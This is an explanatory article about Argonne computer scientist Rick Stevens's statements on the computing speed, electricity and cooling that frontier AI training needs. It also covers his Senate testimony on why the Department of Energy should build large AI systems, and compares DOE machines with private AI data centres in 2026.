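# Rick Stevens on the electric power and computing that frontier AI needs

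## Who is Rick Stevens, and why does his work involve electric power?

Rick Stevens is a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Lemont, Illinois. He is the laboratory's associate director for computing, environment and life sciences, and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. He has spent much of his career planning supercomputers, which join thousands of processors to work on a single problem. In recent years he has also helped plan the artificial intelligence work of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which funds Argonne. Developers train frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, on machines that closely resemble scientific supercomputers. A machine of that size can draw as much electricity as a town, so anyone who plans one also has to plan its power supply and cooling.

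Stevens began programming at 14 and came to Argonne in 1982, while still an undergraduate at Michigan State, according to Tal Rosenberg's February 2023 article in Chicago Magazine. He later earned a doctorate at Northwestern University. According to UChicago Argonne LLC's *Rick L. Stevens*, a biography from the laboratory's operator, he went on to direct its Mathematics and Computer Science Division. From 2000 to 2004 he directed TeraGrid, a National Science Foundation project that linked supercomputers at several sites. His own research leans towards biology. Argonne National Laboratory's profile, *Rick L Stevens*, lists projects on infectious disease, deep learning models for cancer and the effects of low doses of radiation. According to the profile, he also has "significant responsibility" for the national exascale initiative, the programme to build computers about a thousand times faster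 than those of the late 2000s, and for developing a national AI initiative.

That first initiative took well over a decade, and much of the work was persuasion. Serious discussion began in 2007 under George W. Bush, and Stevens told Rosenberg that each change of government meant making the same argument again to new people. "It's not easy to ask for $5 billion," he said. He had already been through this long campaign for public computing money before he testified on AI to the US Senate in 2023 and before DOE set out its own AI programmes, the FASST proposal and the Genesis Mission.

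### Why an energy department runs supercomputers

DOE funds 17 national laboratories and works on nuclear weapons and basic science as well as energy supply. The department dates from 1977, but its oldest laboratories grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project and the Atomic Energy Commission that followed. Argonne, founded in 1946, was the first to be called a national laboratory. Reactor and weapon designers needed far more arithmetic than people could do by hand, and they could not settle every question by experiment. Weapons scientists have relied even more on simulation since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992.

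The laboratories therefore started building computers early. Argonne National Laboratory's AVIDAC, from the 1950s, had a memory of 1,024 words and could do 1,000 multiplications per second. According to Argonne, a smartphone does in one second what would have taken AVIDAC two months.

DOE still owns three of the four fastest machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. A Chinese system, LineShine, held first place in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne came next. El Capitan belongs to the weapons side of the department, while Frontier and Aurora belong to its Office of Science, and outside researchers compete for time on them. The TOP500 covers only systems whose owners submit results, so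 it is a poor guide to how DOE's machines compare with the largest private AI data centres.

### Speed and precision

An exaflop is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second, and engineers call a machine that reaches this speed exascale. A zettascale machine is a thousand times faster, at 10^21 operations per second. These figures mean little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses for each number.

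The TOP500 ranks computers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark in which the computer solves a very large system of linear equations. HPL requires 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Simulations of weather or of a reactor core usually need that precision, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training a neural network tolerates larger rounding errors, so developers of foundation models (large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) do most of the arithmetic with 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need less circuitry, so the same chip can process more of them in the same time.

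Each computing unit, or node, of Aurora has six graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of its arithmetic. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025), the machine's design paper, which Stevens co-wrote, describes separate circuits within each GPU for low-precision work. In the paper's measurements, one GPU performs about 29 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and about 420 trillion at 16 bits, some 14 times as many.

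A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, shows this difference for a whole machine. Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*. The GPUs first solve the equations roughly, mostly with 16-bit numbers. The central processors then calculate at 64 bits how far off the answer is, solve for a correction and add it, repeating until the answer is as good as a 64-bit solution. Aurora reached 1.012 exaflops on the ordinary benchmark and 11.64 on the mixed-precision one. A figure quoted as "exaflops of AI computing" is probably a mixed-precision result, or one at even lower precision, and should not be compared with a TOP500 score.

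### Power, energy and performance per watt

A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour is the energy used at that rate in one hour. Aurora's run of the HPL benchmark shows the difference. HPL takes about (2/3)N³ operations to solve a set of N equations. Goto and colleagues used N = 28,773,888, which requires roughly 1.6 × 10^22 operations. At 1.012 exaflops, that takes about 4 hours and 20 minutes. TOP500 lists Aurora's power draw as 38,698 kilowatts, or 38.7 megawatts, so the run used about 170 megawatt-hours.

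Performance per watt is computing speed divided by electric power. Since a watt is one joule per second, performance per watt is also the number of operations a machine performs per joule of energy. The figures below for DOE's three exascale machines come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), with the efficiencies of Frontier and Aurora calculated from their speed and power.

| Machine | Speed at 64 bits (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Billion operations per second per watt | Speed at mixed precision (exaflops) |
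|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 11.6 |

At 64-bit precision, Aurora draws over 50% more power than Frontier and is a quarter slower. At mixed precision it is slightly faster than Frontier, but TOP500 lists no power readings for those runs, so their efficiency cannot be compared.

The people who planned these machines worried about power early on. In 2007 DOE held meetings at Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge to discuss whether exascale computing was possible, and Stevens took part with his deputy, Michael Papka. Rosenberg wrote that the scientists estimated such a computer would need 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a nuclear power plant. They set a target of 20 megawatts because they thought it would be the most persuasive figure to give the government. Based on their benchmark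 speeds, El Capitan and Frontier met the target, at 16.4 and 18.2 megawatts per exaflop. Aurora needs 38.2, which is nearly twice the target but about one twenty-sixth of the 2007 estimate.

### How much electricity Aurora uses

Aurora has 10,624 nodes, each with two central processors and six GPUs. Allen and colleagues put an active GPU's draw at 500 watts and a central processor's at about 350. A node draws 3.8 kilowatts in normal work, so the GPUs account for nearly four fifths of it. The designers allowed for 4 kilowatts continuously and for bursts of 4.6 kilowatts lasting 5 to 20 milliseconds. In normal work, all the nodes together draw about 40 megawatts, before network switches and storage. That fits the TOP500 reading reasonably well, given that the benchmark ran on only 87 per cent of the nodes.

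The building can supply more than this. An electrical room the size of an aircraft hangar, above the machine, can deliver up to 60 megawatts to Aurora, Argonne's other computers and the rest of the building. Before Aurora was complete, Papka told Rosenberg that 60 was the absolute limit and that the machine would more likely run at 50 to 54, "if that". The later measurement was well below that range. To explain why engineers build in so much spare capacity, Papka cited Mira, an earlier Argonne supercomputer, which had a peak of nine megawatts but, judging by the electricity bills, used about three and a half.

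If Aurora ran all year at its benchmark power, it would use

38.7 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 339,000 megawatt-hours.

An average American home uses roughly 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, so this would supply about 32,000 homes. The true figure could be lower, because HPL keeps the processors busier than most scientific programs do, and every machine has idle hours and maintenance days. An average draw of 30 megawatts would reduce the total to about 263,000 megawatt-hours. The figure could also be higher, because the benchmark left out more than a tenth of the nodes and the reading does not cover the plant that chills the cooling water.

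### Where the heat goes

Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. A chip computes by moving electric charge in and out of billions of tiny switches. The charge loses its energy to the material it passes through, and almost none of that energy is stored in the result. Aurora's cabinets therefore draw 38.7 megawatts and give off about as much heat, from a floor area of about 10,000 square feet. The processors fail if that heat isn't removed.

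Fans cannot remove heat fast enough at that density. For each degree it warms, water carries away more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so Aurora's designers piped water directly to the processors. Papka described 24-inch pipes that bring cold water from a chilling plant and branch into smaller and smaller pipes until they reach the chips. The system holds 44,000 gallons, according to Nuclear News' *Argonne* (2026). If the chilling stopped while the machine was at full load, that water would warm by more than three degrees Celsius every minute.

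Cooling takes electricity too. Warmer cooling water needs less refrigeration, and on cool days outside air can do more of the cooling. *ALCF Sustainability* (Leggett, 2023), a presentation on Argonne's computing facility, gave temperatures of about 64°F (18°C) for Mira's cooling water and about 78°F (26°C) for Aurora's. It also reported that the site used 190 million gallons of treated canal water a year, which saved $1.2 million worth of drinking water. The laboratory was reconsidering whether to warm nearby buildings with waste heat, which had looked too expensive, with a payback time of 25 to 30 years.

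Most of what Chicago Magazine printed about power and cooling came from Papka or from Rosenberg's own reporting. Stevens talked more about keeping such a machine productive. Supercomputers crash, sometimes because they overheat, and the planners had aimed for no more than one crash a day. Stevens explained that the computer constantly saves snapshots of its work so that it can resume from the latest snapshot after a crash. He thought software was harder than hardware at this scale, since one can always add more hardware.

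Stevens was much less relaxed about the next thousandfold step, to zettascale, which he doubted anyone could reach with the existing kind of supercomputer. According to Rosenberg's account of their conversation, a zettascale machine would need a building of 50 million square feet and half a billion dollars of electricity a year. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 950 megawatts of continuous power. To run on that much power, the machine would have to do about 17 times as much 64-bit work per watt as El Capitan does now. For decades such gains came mainly from smaller transistors, but Stevens did not expect much more from them in the next ten years: "I think we're at about the limit." Given his view of the hardware, the electricity estimate looks optimistic unless the work moves to lower precision, as AI training already has.

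### Public statements, 2023 to 2026

Stevens's public statements on AI and large-scale computing in these years include:

- February 2023: interview with Chicago Magazine on Aurora and exascale computing.
- June 2023: remarks on Aurora and generative AI, in CRN's *Intel, HPE Load Aurora Supercomputer With Over 63,000 GPUs, 21,000 CPUs*.
- September 2023: testimony to the US Senate on AI and the Department of Energy.
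- September 2025: the Aurora design paper, as a co-author with Allen and colleagues.
- 9 February 2026: "Rick Stevens on the Genesis Mission and the Future of AI for Science", a media piece that Argonne National Laboratory lists among its news.
- 3 June 2026: "Can AI Agents Replicate Science?", a media piece from the same list.

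## How much computing and electricity does he say the largest models need?

Stevens has given figures for computing speed and training time much more often than for electricity. His clearest power figure is a target he set in May 2024 of 1,000 exaflops of AI computing on 100 megawatts. That same month he described a trillion-parameter model that would take several months to train on a 10-exaflop machine. AIwire's report of that example included no power figure, so any estimate of the energy has to be based on the power that comparable machines draw.

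### Zettascale, 2023

In a 2023 webinar reported by The Next Platform, Stevens expected zettascale computing to take another 15 to 20 years, though the date depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. He thought engineers could approach half a zettaflop at low precision "two or three spins off from now", meaning two or three generations of machines. According to the article, a low-precision zettascale machine would be possible by the end of the decade, but a 64-bit one would probably not be possible before 2035.

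He gave figures for the steps in between in *Exascale and then what…*, a set of slides published by Brookhaven National Laboratory from the same year. His planning targets for 2028 were 10 exaflops at 64-bit precision and more than 100 exaflops for AI at 16- or 8-bit precision. For 2032, they were 50 and more than 1,000 exaflops, respectively. He called full zettascale "plausible" by 2038, after three or four steps that would each increase performance five to ten times.

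Neither source contains a figure in megawatts. In the slides, Stevens put power first in a list of "many many open issues", ahead of bandwidth, memory and the links between processors. In the webinar, he suggested building a permanent base with power, cooling and perhaps optical cabling, and replacing the computing modules on top every two years instead of every five. One reason to take the base seriously, given by Dongarra, Reed and Gannon in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, is that a company can put up a data centre in months, but new power plants and transmission lines take much longer. Designers therefore often have to accept a power limit years before they settle the details of the machine.

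Their figures for Nvidia's chips also support the wide gap between Stevens's two dates. Between the 2022 and 2026 generations, peak 16-bit speed rose from 989 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second, while ordinary 64-bit speed stayed at about 33 trillion. Chipmakers are designing for AI, and those improvements do little to make a 64-bit zettascale machine easier to build.

To get around the problem, Stevens proposed using surrogates to reduce the amount of 64-bit arithmetic. A surrogate is a neural network trained on a simulation's results, which then predicts new results with far less computing. He wrote in the slides that if surrogates made existing programs 1,000 times faster, the result would be "Zettascale now". That speedup was still a hope for most fields, but later in 2023 he told the Senate that early efforts had achieved speedups of 100 times or more for problems such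 as weather prediction and the electronic structure of molecules.

### A hundredfold gain in performance per watt

In his written statement for the Senate hearing on 7 September 2023, *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), Stevens proposed industrial partnerships and hardware research "aimed at achieving 100-fold improvements in performance per watt over ten years". That is an average improvement of about 58% a year (100^(1/10) ≈ 1.58).

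Actual progress has been slower. In *AI energy use*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, efficiency increases 29-fold in ten years and takes nearly 14 years to increase a hundredfold.

Power use would have risen even at the faster rate, because computing speed has grown faster still. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If performance per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, power should grow about 2.3-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a separate estimate that the record for power capacity at one site doubles every ten months, which is also about 2.3-fold a year. At Stevens's 58%, power would still grow 2.1-fold. Performance per watt would have to more than triple every year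 to hold power steady.

The two growth rates are also linked. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that the energy needed to train and run a model of a given ability is falling rapidly, but that developers have more than used up the savings on larger models, which then attract more customers. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would therefore provide much more computing per megawatt but might not reduce total electricity use.

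Dongarra and colleagues also propose a hundredfold improvement, but they measure it as energy per validated scientific result. Better algorithms and moving less data both count towards their goal. They argue that moving data now uses more energy than arithmetic does. A chip that meets Stevens's target on paper could still lose much of the gain while waiting for data.

### A trillion parameters on 10 exaflops

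In May 2024 Stevens gave a talk titled "The Decade Ahead: Building Frontier AI Systems for Science and the Path to ..." at ISC High Performance, a supercomputing conference in Hamburg (Lockwood, *ISC'24 recap*, 2024). According to AIwire's *The Future of AI in Science* (2024), he gave the example of a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which would take several months to train on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with a 10-exaflop mixed-precision machine.

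A common rule, which also appears in Stevens's slides from that month, is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. To process a token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. The example therefore requires

6 × 10^12 parameters × 2 × 10^13 tokens = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

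At a sustained 10 exaflops, or 10^19 operations per second, this takes 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 139 days. Real training runs don't reach the machine's rated speed, because processors wait for data and for one another. At 40% of the rated speed, the run takes about 347 days. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates Frontier, reported that its researchers reached only 30% efficiency with very large models. At that rate, the run would take 463 days.

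"Several months" fits the first of these results best, and Stevens seems to have meant 10 exaflops of useful work. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, slides dated 29 May 2024, he equated 10^26 operations with "10 EF for 100 days" (more exactly, 116 days), which makes no allowance for idle processors. A machine like Aurora could plausibly sustain that rate. Its 63,744 GPUs add up to about 27 exaflops at 16 bits, so training would need to use 37% of that capacity. It would be harder to keep the whole machine working on one model for that long.

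For the energy, Aurora's measured draw of 38.7 megawatts is a reasonable stand-in:

38.7 megawatts × 3,333 hours ≈ 129,000 megawatt-hours.

This much electricity would supply about 12,000 American homes for a year. At 40% of the rated speed, the total rises to about 322,000 megawatt-hours. Both figures exclude the electricity used for cooling. They assume that training draws as much power as the 64-bit benchmark did, that no work is lost to crashes, and that every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and need correspondingly fewer operations.

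The largest omission is the computing done before the final training run. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs make up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If a laboratory divided its computing the same way, developing Stevens's model would take more than four times as much energy as training it once.

### 1,000 exaflops on 100 megawatts

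In the slides of 29 May, Stevens proposed that DOE prepare 1,000 trillion tokens of scientific data over about five years and train around ten frontier models a year. For the next few years, he asked for 200 exaflops of AI computing at a few sites to train models, and another 200 exaflops at about ten sites to run the finished ones.

The data target alone shows why he needed such machines. Training trillion-parameter models once on all 1,000 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^27 operations in total, however the laboratories divided up the data. A machine sustaining 10 exaflops would take 19 years and, at Aurora's power draw, use about 6.4 million megawatt-hours. A 1,000-exaflop machine drawing 100 megawatts and working at 40% of its rated speed would finish in 174 days and use about 417,000 megawatt-hours.

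That power target is consistent with what Stevens had told the Senate. Aurora offers about 0.7 exaflops per megawatt at 16 bits, and the new machine would offer 10, about 14 times as much. His schedule had 1,000-exaflop systems arriving in fiscal year 2030, six years after the talk, and growth of 58% a year over six years gives a factor of 16.

### "100,000 AI exaflop"

In AIwire's *Argonne's Rick Stevens on Energy, AI, and a New Kind of Science* (June 2024), Stevens said that large foundation models "take many months on exascale-class machines", so the laboratories would need hardware dedicated to training. Aurora and Frontier, which outside scientists share, cannot easily fill that role. AIwire also quoted him as saying that DOE's programme was building even larger machines, "heading towards this 100,000 AI exaflop class devices".

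That figure is probably wrong, because it is 100 times the 1,000 exaflops in the slides he had presented weeks earlier. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), a later presentation from Brookhaven, also gives the aim as "pathways to zettascale systems for AI", and zettascale is 1,000 exaflops. Even at Stevens's target efficiency, 100,000 exaflops would draw 10,000 megawatts, which is more than the largest power plant in the United States can generate (about 7,000 megawatts, by Ostrovsky's account).

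The printed interview has at least one other likely mishearing, "multi-access scale class hardware", where Stevens almost certainly said "multi-exascale-class". He may likewise have said "a hundred, a thousand AI exaflop", which would match the targets in his slides of 100 exaflops for 2027 and 1,000 for 2030. Until someone checks the recording, 1,000 exaflops is the safer figure to attribute to him.

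### Smaller models, better data and low-power chips

Stevens suggested that training could require fewer resources. AIwire reported that at ISC he pointed to smaller models with high-quality data and to less complex methods. In his Senate testimony he had already called for algorithms that learn from less data.

The rule of six operations gives an estimate of how much this can save. One of his May slides described a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, as close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. He put Llama 3's training data at 15 trillion tokens. Training such a model takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At a sustained 10 exaflops, that would take 42 days and use about 39,000 megawatt-hours at Aurora's draw. The 70-billion-parameter version would take about a week.

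Stevens used "lower complexity" to mean changes such as reducing the computation needed for attention, the step in which a language model relates the tokens of a text to one another. In the standard method, the computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes four times as much computation. It grows more slowly in newer methods. Stevens put these trends on a slide about risk, under the heading that the risk landscape "could change quickly", since anything that makes training cheaper for a national laboratory also makes it cheaper for everyone else.

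Lockwood, who worked on AI infrastructure at Microsoft and heard the ISC talk, thought Stevens had not taken his own remedies far enough. Lockwood called dense trillion-parameter models a "blunt instrument" and argued that small models, trained or adapted for one field, would serve most scientific uses. Scientists who cannot afford a million dollars' worth of GPUs could also use them. He was probably right about many individual tasks. But frontier companies have mostly used better methods to build more capable models, and their largest training runs have kept growing.

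Stevens is less specific about hardware remedies. He told the Senate that specialised designs and "low-power processing units" would make it affordable to deploy AI widely. This applies more to running models than to training them. He also expected AI to help engineers design more efficient chips. Argonne was already testing processors from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore, Groq and Intel's Habana Labs, and in the 2023 webinar he left open whether any of them would replace the general-purpose GPU.

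### Company training runs and data centres in late 2026

The operation count in Stevens's ISC example, 1.2 × 10^26, still looks realistic. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 operations. Companies now do this work on much larger machines. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's data to put the largest training run up to August 2026 at over 100 megawatts, more than two and a half times what Aurora draws.

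The sites are larger still. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. These are estimates of capacity, not actual use, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's capacity is roughly 27 times Aurora's draw and exceeds the 1,000 megawatts of the 2007 exascale estimate. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

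In June Epoch AI projected that by November the Abilene site would have the computing power of a million H100s, the Nvidia chip it uses as a unit. Each H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a million of them provide almost exactly one zettaflop. Stevens had expected low-precision machines to reach this level around the end of the decade, and his planning target for DOE was 2032. But his electricity estimate was about right for low-precision AI work. The zettascale electricity bill he gave Chicago Magazine implied about 950 megawatts, compared with Abilene's 824.

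The table applies the ISC example, 1.2 × 10^26 operations, to three machines. The last row is Stevens's target from May 2024.

| Machine | Training speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Time | Energy (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-exaflop machine with Aurora's draw, at full speed | 10 | 38.7 | 139 days | 129,000 |
| The same machine at 40% | 4 | 38.7 | 347 days | 322,000 |
| Stargate Abilene at 40% | 396 | 824 | 3.5 days | 69,000 |
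| 1,000 exaflops on 100 megawatts, at 40% | 400 | 100 | 3.5 days | 8,300 |

The Abilene row is hypothetical, since companies usually divide a site among many jobs, and one training run might not use all of it efficiently. Compared with the Aurora-like machine at the same 40%, Abilene would need about a hundredth of the time and about a fifth of the electricity. The energy falls less than the time because most of Abilene's extra speed comes from having more chips and more power.

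Abilene, a leading site of late 2026, provides about 1.2 exaflops per megawatt, roughly an eighth of Stevens's target. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the industry would reach the target in about six years, around the start of 2033. Counting 8-bit operations, which Stevens's definition of AI computing allowed, roughly doubles the speed of current chips and makes the date about two years earlier. Argonne will not have a site on the companies' scale in the meantime. The 100,000-GPU cluster it expects in 2027, according to Power Magazine (2026), would be smaller than any of the companies' three largest sites.

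## Why does he think the Department of Energy should build large AI systems?

Stevens argues that no other part of the government has the computers, scientific data, staff and secure sites needed to build large AI systems, and that commercial models will not meet all of DOE's needs. He made this case most fully on 7 September 2023 to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which oversees the department. David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, presented the FASST proposal at the same hearing. The other witnesses were Anna Puglisi, a Georgetown University specialist in Chinese technology policy, and Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which builds DOE's exascale machines.

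### The case he made to the Senate

In his written testimony, Stevens put AI in the same class as electricity and computers. He thought it "quite possible" that sufficiently powerful AI would deliver a century of progress in ten years. In that case, he argued, whichever country led in AI would also lead in science, energy and security. He cited estimates that Chinese public investment could reach $26 billion a year by 2026. He based his view of what AI could do for DOE on seven "town hall" meetings over four years, which drew more than 1,300 scientists and engineers from all 17 laboratories, over 30 universities and dozens of companies.

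He then argued that only a large organisation could build such systems. The leading AI groups had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of models. They spent months on the initial training, many more months on refinement and safety, and still more on versions for particular uses. He said that doing this for science and security, ahead of other countries, would take "a project of similar scale and investment as the Manhattan Project". Stevens gave the senators no budget, but the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

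Stevens said DOE was the only agency that could do the project because it "has all the resources under one roof", according to Rev's transcript of the hearing, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. He added that private industry and universities would be partners. Some of DOE's resources have held up better than others since then.

DOE's exascale machines were a strong reason in 2023 to have it build large AI systems. Frontier was the fastest computer on the TOP500 list, and Wheeler described it to the senators as the world's largest AI system. By late 2026, OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 36 times Aurora's computing capacity at 16 bits. DOE's existing machines are no longer a reason to give it the job, but its experience running them may be.

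**Scientific data.** Stevens wrote that DOE had thousands of times more scientific data than the largest AI models were trained on. This is plausible if the data is measured in bytes. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text at about four bytes per token. Stevens spoke of exabytes of DOE data, and a single exabyte is more than 16,000 times as much. But much of the DOE data is highly repetitive simulation output, and a model may learn little from most of it. Stevens's May 2024 target for usable training data was 1,000 trillion tokens, only 67 times as much as Llama 3 was trained on.

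The laboratories employ over 70,000 people, including support staff. Few of them have trained a large language model, and Turk conceded that companies could pay "an awful lot more". He thought the best computers would attract good people anyway, and that laboratories could hire more flexibly than the civil service. Stevens told the committee that over 60% of computer science graduate students in the United States were born abroad, and that DOE could not build the workforce it needed without them.

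Of what DOE has to offer, companies would find its secure sites hardest to copy, since the laboratories already handle classified nuclear weapons data. That security is hard to reconcile with the need for foreign staff. Senator John Barrasso spent much of his time on the more than 4,000 Chinese nationals working at the laboratories. If DOE kept its most powerful model in a classified enclave, many of the people Stevens wanted to recruit could not use it.

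"Under one roof" is a fair claim when DOE is compared with other government agencies. The National Science Foundation, for example, mostly funds research at universities and has nothing like DOE's classified laboratories. But nobody at the hearing had much reason to argue for another agency. Stevens's own laboratory stood to gain from the funding, Turk spoke for the department, and Wheeler's company sold it supercomputers. The committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, also wanted Congress to expand DOE's programmes instead of creating duplicates elsewhere. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) described the session much as its headline does.

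Argonne National Laboratory now expects a 100,000-GPU cluster in 2027. Its *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes three smaller systems, Minerva, Janus and Tara, built with support from Nvidia, HPE and World Wide Technology. They are mainly for inference, which means running models that are already trained. In the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*, Stevens said that inference helps scientists test hypotheses and design experiments. That is a more modest use of AI than the one he had proposed to the Senate, and it doesn't require DOE to train the model itself.

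### Why not use commercial AI?

Stevens raised this objection himself, using GPT-4 as his example. He thought researchers should use commercial systems as much as possible where they were the best tool and secrecy was not a concern. He also expected companies to offer versions that better protected users' data, and said laboratories should adopt them. But he gave three reasons why DOE would still need its own models.

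The first reason he gave was that commercial systems "will never be deeply trained" on the quantity and variety of specialised data that the laboratories manage. This is probably still true of raw data from experiments and simulations, which companies have little commercial reason to collect. It matters less than it did in 2023, because commercial models in 2026 don't have to learn everything in training. They can search a laboratory's files, write a program to analyse a dataset and run a simulation. They are also much better at scientific reasoning than GPT-4 was. The argument is strongest for data that doesn't resemble text or code, such as measurements of the atmosphere, but a fairly small specialised model may be enough for such data.

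His second reason was trust. DOE wanted to use AI for scientific analysis and to operate "complex and life-critical systems", so it needed models with known training data and outputs that it could validate. He is still right about training data. The leading companies do not publish theirs in full, so a laboratory cannot be sure whether a model solved a test problem or was trained on the answer. A DOE model would fix that, but it would not necessarily be more reliable. When Manchin asked about safety, Stevens said that nobody, including the laboratories, yet knew how to make models reliably follow human values. Scientists can also check a commercial model's predictions by experiment, as they would any other prediction.

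He also wanted DOE to check other developers' models. He told Manchin that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China, far too many for people to evaluate by hand. DOE could use its supercomputers and other AI systems to do much of the testing. His written testimony called the department a "trusted neutral party" for this work, though it would be a little less neutral if it were also building a competitor to the models it was testing.

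His third reason was security. He wanted the most powerful models in secure enclaves, where researchers could develop and test them and connect them to robotic laboratories and supercomputers. Events have weakened this part of his case the most. In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that OpenAI's reasoning models would run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that was to join a classified network, for use by all three nuclear weapons laboratories. A laboratory can therefore run a commercial model on a secure machine. DOE would still depend on a company to supply and update the model, and would not control how the company trained it. That drawback matters for weapons work, but it supports a much narrower argument than his original one.

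His answers make a good case for DOE to own secure computers, prepare its scientific data and keep a team that can train and test large models. They do not show that DOE must match the companies' largest general-purpose models. Showing that would require an important scientific task that a commercial model could not do even with access to DOE's data, and Stevens did not give the Senate an example.

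### How AI would serve the energy mission

Stevens also argued that AI would help DOE with its energy work. He told the Senate that it could improve control of fusion reactors, keep the electricity grid stable as sources and demand became more varied, and speed up research on batteries, small modular reactors and carbon capture. He went into more detail in June 2024, when AIwire interviewed him about *AI for Energy*, a 70-page Argonne report he co-authored. The report covers nuclear energy, the power grid, carbon management, energy storage and energy materials.

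For nuclear power, he focused on licensing. Getting a construction permit and operating licence for a new American reactor can take more than five years, and sometimes decades. The report proposed training language models on scientific literature, technical documents and operating data to guide applicants through the rules. Stevens thought the same kind of model could help with licences for wind and solar projects. These models would save time on preparing and checking documents, but would do less about delays with other causes, such as an unfinished design or a regulator with too few reviewers.

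For the grid, he imagined an expert model covering engineering, regulations and geopolitics. His favourite application was Stormer, a neural network that forecasts global weather up to 14 days ahead. According to AIwire, it is at least as accurate as conventional methods, which solve the equations of the atmosphere's motion step by step. It is also much faster, and Stevens said it could produce a 10-day forecast in a few minutes. A wind farm operator could use it to plan maintenance for calm days, and better forecasts of supply and demand would let a grid run more efficiently.

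In materials research, Stevens hoped to use models for inverse design, in which a researcher specifies a property and the model proposes a material that has it. He gave the example of a material that turns purple when light shines on it. Chemists normally start by proposing a material, then make it and measure its properties, often working through thousands of candidates. Stevens acknowledged that it was an open question whether models could predict phenomena that scientists did not already know about.

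AIwire asked how anyone could safely use such tools in a nuclear reactor. Stevens replied that people make mistakes too, and that engineers should study how complex systems already fail. He compared AI to a baseball player who hits many home runs but also strikes out a lot. As a remedy, he described uncertainty quantification, in which a model estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. He called this a huge area of research, so DOE could not yet rely on it.

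These are good reasons for an energy department to work on AI, but only some of them require a frontier model. Stormer is a specialised system, and a fusion reactor controller needs speed more than knowledge. The licensing assistant and the grid expert come closest to needing the very large machines that Stevens wanted.

### What he has said about power supply and land

Stevens did not discuss electricity supply for AI or the use of laboratory land for data centres in his written testimony or his answers at the hearing. Senator John Hickenlooper, who mentioned a computing centre in Colorado, asked Wheeler the only question that touched on efficient data centres. Stevens did address how much electricity computers use. He said that AI could help design hardware that would "save a huge amount of energy", and his written testimony included the performance-per-watt target.

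A search of his other public remarks found no statement on where large AI systems should be built or who should generate their power. The closest he came was suggesting a permanent base with power and cooling in 2023, but he did not say where to put it or how to supply it.

In September 2024 the same Senate committee pressed DOE officials about the strain that AI put on the grid, as Davidson (2024) reported in *Senators question DOE on AI, data center energy use*. By April 2025 Turk had left the government and was testifying to a House committee as a visiting fellow at Columbia University. Turk (2025) noted in *Testimony of David M. Turk* that data centres had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use up to 12% by 2028. He argued that the country could not rule out any tool that might quickly provide more power for them.

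### DOE's offer of federal land

That same month, DOE identified 16 of its sites as places where companies might build data centres quickly. Data Center Frontier's *U.S. Advances AI Data Center Push with RFI for Infrastructure* said the sites offered security, existing infrastructure, nearby researchers, and access to power and water. Argonne was on the list, and the article cited its history with an experimental reactor, EBR-II, although Argonne had operated that reactor in Idaho, not at its Illinois site.

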